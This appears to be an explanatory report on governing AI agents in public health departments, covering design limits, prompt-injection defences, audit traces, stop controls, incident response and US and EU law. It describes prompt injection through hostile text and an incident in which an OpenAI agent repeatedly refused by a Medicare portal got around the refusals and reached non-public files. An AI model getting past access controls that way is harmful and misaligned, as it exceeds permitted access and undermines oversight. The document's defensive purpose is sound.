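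Four agents run in a fixed order. The first sorts the hospital's diagnosis and test codes, the second trains a predictive model, and the third scores patients with it. The fourth reads up to ten notes for each of the highest-scoring patients and removes those who have already had the test or do not need it. Each agent has one goal, a fixed set of skills and one output, which the next agent uses.

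The researchers switched off web browsing so that the agents could not accidentally send patient data to an outside site. This also keeps the agents from reading malicious web pages, but it means they cannot look up new information. If measles guidance changed, a measles agent with the same setting would use the old version until staff loaded the new one.

All calls to the LLM go to a service inside the hospital's firewall, so health data is not exposed to outside products, a risk CDC warns about. The hospital has to maintain that service and can use only the models it offers. Liu and colleagues say that institutions' different policies on giving LLMs access to patient databases make it hard to test the system elsewhere.

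The fixed skills are written instructions with validated scripts or example database queries. In an early version without these scripts, the researchers found the agents' behaviour hard to control and reproduce. The scripts make results more consistent, but somebody has to write them and update them whenever the database changes. They also do not prevent an agent from doing other things, because the agents run on Codex CLI, an OpenAI tool that can write and run its own code. The database account therefore still has to block what an agent should not do.

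The system saves its progress after each patient, so after an interruption it resumes without repeating finished work. In an agent that sends messages, this would help prevent families from receiving the same text twice. The agent could still send a duplicate if the software crashed after sending a message but before recording that it was sent. If every message carries a unique number, the messaging service can reject the duplicate. The saved files contain patient data and need the same protection as the patient records.

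The researchers disabled tracing to protect privacy, which leaves less evidence if something goes wrong. That choice is less suitable for a health department, which can instead keep the traces on its own servers.

The restricted system still did useful work. A genetic counsellor reviewed 15 of its strongest candidates without knowing how it had rated them, and judged 12 worth contacting about a test. Another met the medical criteria but already had a test order, which the fourth agent had missed. With so few patients reviewed, the true share worth contacting could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The study did not compare the system with a less restricted version or try to attack it, so the results cannot show how much protection each restriction gives.

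### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the LLM will follow them. The hostile comment field in the sandbox test set is an example. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that current LLMs enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and that developers may never fully solve the problem. It advises developers to reduce the harm a successful attack can do.

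Agents that scan news or read public inboxes are especially exposed, because anyone can publish a page that a news scanner collects, and a health department cannot make strangers prove their identity before reporting a sick child. The measles agent would face the same risk if it read parents' replies.

Telling the model to ignore such instructions makes it less likely to follow them, but doesn't rule it out. If a model ignores 99% of hostile messages and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 200 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance may be higher if the sender learns from failed attempts. By contrast, a messaging service that accepts only recipients from the case register blocks an outside address regardless of why the model entered it.

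The danger is greatest when one agent reads text from strangers, can open private records and can send information out. A department can avoid this combination by splitting the work. One component reads the public inbox and has no access to the register. It fills in a form with dates, numbers and choices from a list, and ordinary software checks the form before the measles agent receives it. The form should have no free-text box, since a hostile instruction could pass through it. Some emails will not fit the form, and a person has to read those.

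India's Health Sentinel already has this kind of protection. Its LLM only extracts a few facts from each article, so a hostile article might add a false event or hide a real one, but it could not make the LLM send an alert.

Narrow permissions do not protect an agent against false data. Yang and colleagues warn that someone could feed such data to surveillance agents, and they want systems to authenticate what they receive. An agent may report an outbreak after reading twenty invented news stories about a cluster of severe coughs, even if the stories contain no hidden instructions. An analyst who calls a local clinic is much more likely to notice that the stories are false.

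### The Medicare portal incident

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take to detect unauthorised access by an agent and tell the right people. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament. Because the agent belonged to OpenAI and lacked those safeguards, the incident does not show how often an agency's own agent would break its limits, and an agency's limits on its own agent would not have prevented it.

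The harm was small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

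The table gives the dates in Australian time, which is why the access falls on 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
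| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the access while reviewing billions of past runs, then took another 29 days to report it. It wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company's response was not good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He credited this monitoring when the company later told the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That is a clear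 improvement, but it is one case and the company's own account.

The government had also missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. The portal was an old system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A parliamentary committee later called for an immediate review of the protections on all government data, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

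Even a health department that never buys an agent should watch for unusual requests to its public websites, because other people's agents can reach them. It should also disconnect old systems that do not need to be online. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent before the agent found a way around it. Repeated refusals should therefore alert a person, whether the agent belongs to the department or to someone else.

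A department should also publish a security contact that somebody monitors every day, with a rule for reaching senior staff. Staff at Services Australia read OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend passed before they began to test the report. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A department doesn't have to wait for new reporting laws, because its contract with a supplier can require a phone call within a day of any incident.

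### What the trace must contain

OpenAI could find a two-month-old incident only because it had kept records of its agents' runs. For the measles agent, an investigator would need:

- the case number, the start and end times, and whoever or whatever started the run
- the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and guidance
- each piece of text the agent read, with its source and the time
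- each tool call, with the account it used, its inputs and the result
- every action that a limit blocked
- each approval, with the reviewer's name, what the screen showed, how long the review took and any corrections
- the old and new values of every changed field
- the text, recipients and delivery status of every message.

Suppose a nurse discovers that the agent merged the twins' records. The trace should show her the two original entries, the query that brought them together and every later step that used the merged record. IT staff can then search other traces for merges based on the same evidence. If the trace held only the final contact list, they would have to review every case by hand.

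An LLM can also explain what it did. Investigators should keep the explanation but not rely on it, because it is also generated text and may not give the real cause of the agent's actions. The tool calls and their results are better evidence. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete its traces. A colleague who did not work on the case should occasionally try to reconstruct a run from its trace alone.

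Traces also create a privacy risk, because they gather details of the patient, his family and his classmates in one place. The department can reduce this risk by storing each record's number and version instead of a copy of the record, if the register keeps old versions. Few people should be able to open the traces, and the system should log each time someone does.

Keeping traces longer helps investigators but exposes more personal data if someone breaks in. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the access and the first warning, so an agency that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the access left to examine. An agency could balance these concerns by keeping full traces for six months, then keeping only the times, versions, actions and approvals for several years. These periods are only examples, and records law may require different ones. Once an incident begins,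 staff should suspend deletion for every run that might be involved.

### Stopping the agent and working by hand

Anyone who supervises the agent, including the nurse on duty and the IT staff on call, should be able to stop it without asking permission. Losing some hours of work to a needless stop is better than stopping the agent late, when it may have sent hundreds of wrong messages. Restarting it should be harder and follow the same rules as restoring its powers after a rollback.

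The stop control should cancel the agent's accounts and block the messaging service, rather than send the agent an instruction, so that it works whatever the LLM does next. It also has to stop messages that the agent has already queued, including any on a supplier's servers. A second control that blocks only sending is useful when a nurse suspects a fault in the messages but still needs the searches. Staff should test both controls every few months, since a control that worked at launch may not cover a tool that somebody added later.

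Once the agent is off, staff have to take over its cases. Every hour, the department should save a list of open cases that staff can read without the agent. The list should include each family's phone number, the steps already completed and the hours left in which a vaccine can help. Nurses also need paper or spreadsheet forms and their own passwords for every registry.

Staffing is harder because, on the earlier assumptions, the department needs three nurses to handle 40 reports a day with the agent and ten without it. Three nurses with six hours each can prepare about 12 contact lists a day by hand, so the other 28 would wait. The department should arrange in advance to borrow nurses from neighbouring counties, and should start with the families who have the least time left. Yang and colleagues recommend regular training in "manual mode". A drill in which the agent is switched off for a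 morning would also show whether staff can work from the list of open cases.

### The first day of an incident

Suppose the twins were at school on Monday morning, and at nine on Wednesday their mother mentions on the phone that the girl is ill too. The nurse finds that the agent merged the twins' records and that nobody has warned the 25 children in the girl's class. A vaccine can still protect those children if they get it within about 24 hours.

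1. **First 15 minutes.** The nurse stops the agent. IT staff preserve the traces and suspend deletion, and somebody starts a written log of what the department knew and when.
2. **First two hours.** One named person takes charge. Nurses call the 25 families from the school's own class register, without waiting for anyone to explain the fault. At ten minutes a call, three nurses need about an hour and a half.
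3. **By early afternoon.** IT staff search the traces for other merges of the same kind and list the cases that used them. Nurses recheck open cases first, because those families may still have time to act.
4. **By mid-afternoon.** The person in charge informs the health officer, the privacy lead, the school and the supplier, and checks which legal reporting deadlines apply.
5. **By evening.** The department has contacted the other people affected, or has a list of those it could not reach and a named person who will try again. The agent stays off overnight.

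A department should treat early findings about who was affected as provisional. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister said the OpenAI agent's contact with three other websites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's, appeared normal. Infobae later reported that the state's premier had described an OpenAI agent accessing a research database at that bureau. This may have been a separate event, but a department that announces too early that nothing else was affected may have to retract that statement.

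Families in different situations need different messages. Parents of an exposed child need to know where to get a vaccine and by what hour. Parents whom the agent warned by mistake need to know that their child was not exposed and does not have to stay at home. If the agent opened someone's record without good reason, the department should tell that person what the record contained and who could have seen it. In every message, the department should admit the mistake, give a phone number that a person will answer and say when it will send more news, without identifying the sick children. A nurse should write the messages, and staff should send them through a system that the agent does not use.

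## Legal duties and who answers for the result

A health department is responsible for an order it issues, whether an officer or an AI agent wrote it. The other rules depend on where the department is and which level of government runs it. Some of the best-known documents on AI in government apply only to federal agencies, and others are not legally binding.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

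In the United States, the most detailed requirements come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) places extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, people's civil liberties, privacy, access to education, or health and safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

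In healthcare, OMB presumes that a use of AI is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for diagnosing or treating patients, assessing their risk, or allocating care under public insurance. It presumes the same of translation that directly informs an agency decision, which could include translating interview notes. Outbreak surveillance, contact tracing and vaccination reminders are not on the list of presumed high-impact uses, but unlisted uses still count if they meet the general definition. A federal agency's use of an agent to choose which children to exclude from school would meet it, while a literature scan usually would not.

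For high-impact uses, federal agencies must:

- **Test before deployment**, in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice. An agency that cannot see inside the model can query it and examine the output.
- **Assess the impact**, including the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
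- **Monitor the system** for harm and for changes in the software, its data or its setting.
- **Train its operators and oversee it**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal**, when appropriate.
- **Take feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate.

An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the tool, with two exceptions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots are also exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency follows the requirements where practicable. Many public health agents are still in pilots, so the exemption could cover them when they are least proven. A family cannot opt out of a school exclusion, so a county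 that copies the federal rules should not exempt pilots of compulsory measures.

Whether an agent counts as high-impact depends largely on what "principal basis" means. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the federal personnel office explained in August 2026 how it applies the term to hiring. An AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides from it, but it is if the official merely ratifies the output. On this reading, an approval button alone would not take an agent out of the high-impact category. The approval records in the agent's traces would help show whether the official reviewed the underlying record independently.

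Enforcement has been uneven. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) commits every division, including CDC and FDA, to meet the requirements by 3 April 2026 or stop using the tools that don't comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that HHS was one of several departments that had not published an updated inventory after the deadline, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the requirements. Other agencies had reclassified uses as not high-impact, which removed the extra duties.

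HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, announced in December 2025, promises especially strict controls for high-impact uses. It proposes to measure progress by the share of these uses with completed assessments and independent reviews. That would measure completed paperwork, which does not establish that the tools are safe.

Under its *AI Strategy* for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, CDC plans to evaluate and pilot AI agents, and to deploy them where appropriate. It will treat AI in its own systems as federal information systems under federal information security law, and will apply federal privacy law to personal data.

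### What reaches a county department

Very little of this binds a state or county. OMB's memo covers federal executive agencies and AI that others use on their behalf. It creates no rights for the public, so a family could not sue a county for breaking it. HHS (2025) says its strategy focuses primarily on internal operations and federal use. CDC offers state and local agencies training and resources, and its guidance on deep research is also advisory. A grant or contract could make some of these terms binding, so a department should check its funding agreements.

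Older laws matter more to a county, and they apply whether a nurse or an agent does the work. State health law determines who may exclude a child from school and on what grounds. State privacy and public records laws also apply, and the US Constitution requires fair procedure when government restricts someone's liberty. Federal civil rights law prohibits discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers some health departments only in part, because it applies mainly to care providers and insurers. FERPA, another federal law, limits what schools may disclose about pupils, including attendance lists, but has an exception for health emergencies.

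### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds both public and private bodies. A public health use can be high-risk if the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is on a list in the Act, which includes deciding who is eligible for essential public services such as healthcare, and triaging emergency patients. Most literature scans and routine outbreak monitoring meet neither condition.

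The list also includes systems intended to determine access to schools. The legislators probably had admissions in mind, and it is unclear whether a 21-day health exclusion counts. A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if the system only does a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles individuals. A department that used an agent to rate each child's risk should therefore get legal advice.

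Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the body that uses the system must give these people the training, authority and support they need, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The experiments on wrong AI advice suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection on its own.

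The EU's duties for high-risk AI are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrow, especially for health data, and the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) add that such decisions should not concern a child. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Exclusion notices could likewise count as automated decisions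 if an officer approves them without reading the evidence.

### Guidance for agents and for health

Singapore has the most prominent government framework specifically for AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. An update in May added case studies and advice on agents supplied by other companies, multi-agent systems, and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

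Data protection regulators have also begun to address agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the French regulator has issued a note and that the British and Spanish regulators have commented.

WHO's guidance covers AI for health in general and, more recently, large multimodal models, which work with images and sound as well as text. Its principles include safety, transparency, accountability, equity and protecting human autonomy. WHO does not appear to have published anything specific to agents. Its principles can help a county decide whether to use software to exclude children at all, but Singapore's framework is more useful for deciding what the software may access and where it must stop.

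### A notice to the wrong family

Suppose a department lets the agent send school exclusion notices once the health officer has approved them, despite the earlier advice that the agent should only assemble the file. Two boys at the school have the same name. One is unvaccinated and was exposed to measles, and the other is vaccinated and was not exposed. The agent takes the address from the wrong record, and the officer approves the notice in a batch of 25 with one click. The vaccinated boy's parents receive an order to keep him at home for 21 days, while the exposed boy's parents hear nothing.

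**The department** issued the order, so it must withdraw the order and tell the school. It also has to reach the exposed boy's family while a vaccine can still help, and check whether the notice revealed private information about him. In the EU, it would usually have to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

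Whether an American family could get compensation depends largely on state law. Many states limit claims against public bodies and set short deadlines for filing them. A constitutional claim would be difficult, because the US Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that an official's negligence alone does not violate the right to due process. The parents would have a stronger case if the county had a policy of approving notices unread, since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) makes local governments liable for violations caused by their own policies or customs.

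The health officer has the legal power to exclude a child, so the decision is hers even if she only clicked "approve". But the department may have given her five minutes to review 25 notices without the source records. Adam and colleagues describe a "moral crumple zone", in which responsibility is spread across suppliers, managers and users until something goes wrong, then falls unfairly on the system's operator. To prevent this, the department should record who designed the approval process and who set the workload, and hold them responsible for their part.

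**The supplier** owes the department what the contract promises, but it has no contract with the parents. The parents could try to sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the fault lay in the product and not in the county's records or settings. The EU's new product liability rules cover products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, so missed lessons alone would not qualify. The family will usually complain to the department, which can try to recover its costs from the supplier.

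The family needs a quick way to challenge the order. The notice should include the officer's name, the evidence, a statement that software helped prepare the order, and the phone number of someone who can suspend it. A 21-day exclusion covers about 15 school days. If a formal hearing takes two weeks, the boy misses about ten of them even if his parents win. A nurse could check his date of birth and vaccination record against the case file the same day. If the nurse upholds the order, the parents should still be able to go to a hearing or to court.

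An appeal doesn't help the exposed boy, because his parents don't know there is anything to appeal. So whenever staff withdraw a notice, they should look for the person who was meant to receive it.

### Contract terms that decide whether the agency can investigate

The department can explain a mistake only if it can get the evidence. It needs to settle its access to that evidence before it signs the contract, because after an incident the supplier has a reason to release as little as possible.

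| Contract term | What the department should get | Use after the wrong notice |
|---|---|---|
| Access to traces | Complete, readable traces on its own servers | Staff can see where the two boys' records were confused |
| Notice of model changes | Advance warning, and the version number in every trace | Staff can tell whether the fault began with an update and which other notices to recheck |
| Audit | The right to test the agent and inspect the supplier's settings, with an outside expert if needed | The department does not have to rely on the supplier's explanation |
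| Exit | The right to leave, with all data and traces and help with the move | It can stop using the agent without losing evidence |
| Cost of errors | A clear split of the costs of corrections and claims | The supplier pays for faults in its product, and the county for faults in its records |

Access to traces is the most urgent of these. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises federal agencies that material left on a supplier's platform is not necessarily a federal record. It is more likely to become one if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. States have their own records laws, but a county that leaves its traces with the supplier may similarly have neither a copy nor a clear duty to keep one.

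HHS aims for similar terms in its own contracts. It will strongly encourage auditable models and avoid arrangements that make it hard to switch suppliers. It will also bar suppliers from using its data to train separate models without explicit consent. Federal buyers must now decide at the start whether a purchase involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A small county has much less bargaining power than HHS, so it may do better to buy through a state contract that already includes these terms.

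### Testing PH-RAIC on the case

Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed (2026), in *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, try to turn general principles into things a public health agency can do. Their framework has four domains. Applied to the wrong notice, each raises a useful question:

- **Strategic governance and alignment:** Who approved this use, who monitors it, and who takes charge when it fails?
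- **Data and infrastructure stewardship:** Did the department check whether its registers can tell apart children with the same name?
- **Participatory design, equity and public engagement:** Are wrong notices more common in some communities, and can families complain easily?
- **Lifecycle oversight, learning and decommissioning:** How many wrong notices should lead staff to suspend or retire the agent?

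A department that had answered the second question might have prevented the error. But PH-RAIC's two worked examples are a model that raises outbreak alerts and a system that drafts messages for human editors. The framework does not separate permission to read a record from permission to act on it, or specify where an agent must stop for approval. It also suggests letting people opt out, which does not work for a compulsory order. A department could use PH-RAIC to plan its governance, but to set the agent's limits it would still need Singapore's framework or its own job description for the agent.

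The evidence for PH-RAIC is thin. Nine experts rated its contents, and average agreement that the practices were relevant ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across the four domains, above the preset minimum of 0.80. Zahid and colleagues also report that every practice reached at least 0.78 on a second measure of agreement, but this seems inconsistent with their other results. Only seven of the nine experts rated some practices favourably, which by the standard formula gives (7 − 4.5) ÷ 4.5, or 0.56. The experts may have answered a further question, but the methods section does not mention one. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real agencies.

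### Whether agents need new rules

There is a good case that existing public law is enough. An unlawful exclusion is still unlawful if an agent prepared it, and the department cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software. The law already deals with similar human mistakes, such as a nurse sending a letter to the wrong address. Rules written for today's agents could soon be out of date, while duties of fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment have survived many changes in technology. Some governments even want fewer rules during trials. Utah, for example, agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules.

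This view is weak because public law mostly deals with decisions people know about. In the twins' case nobody issued an order, so the parents of the children who missed a warning had nothing to appeal. OMB recognises this risk and includes cases where AI "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action". Existing law also rarely requires a supplier to keep traces or announce a new model version. OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare incident shows the risk of leaving notification to a company's discretion.

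On balance, existing law already settles who is responsible for an agent's actions, and a new legal status for agents would only confuse the matter. The law's gaps are in evidence and timing. Keeping traces for a minimum period, reporting serious incidents by a fixed deadline, and giving notice of model changes would fill most of them. A department can put all of these duties in a contract now, so legislation would mainly help small departments that cannot negotiate such a contract.

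### Telling the public and involving it

People can challenge an agent's mistakes only if they know the department uses an agent. Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses, with HHS listing the most. Part of the 70% increase came from changes in reporting, and agencies differed widely in how many uses they labelled high-impact, so the inventories are a poor guide to risk.

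A county could publish a more useful one-page summary. For the measles agent, it would list the records the agent reads, the actions it may take, who approves them, how many errors staff found in the past year and whom to call about a mistake. The summary should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the exact limits on the messaging service.

Families also need to know who else can see the data. Adam and colleagues warn that outbreak tools can end up being used for commercial, border or police surveillance. A parent who fears that a contact list will reach immigration officers may not name the people her son met, and the agent cannot trace contacts nobody reports. The department should find out what the law allows, forbid other uses in its contract where it can, and avoid promising more confidentiality than it can provide.

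Community members can improve the system before it goes live. For example, Somali-speaking parents could read a draft exclusion notice and point out wording that is easy to misunderstand, or that their family names do not fit the pattern the register uses. There is little time for this in an outbreak. Zahid and colleagues suggest quick consultation for urgent decisions and longer involvement for systems with greater impact. A department could agree on the notice and the appeal process with a standing panel of parents, school staff and clinicians in a quiet month, then ask two or three members to check any urgent changes by phone. The department should also show the panel the error figures and publish the panel's advice, so that it has to explain publicly any decision not to follow that advice.
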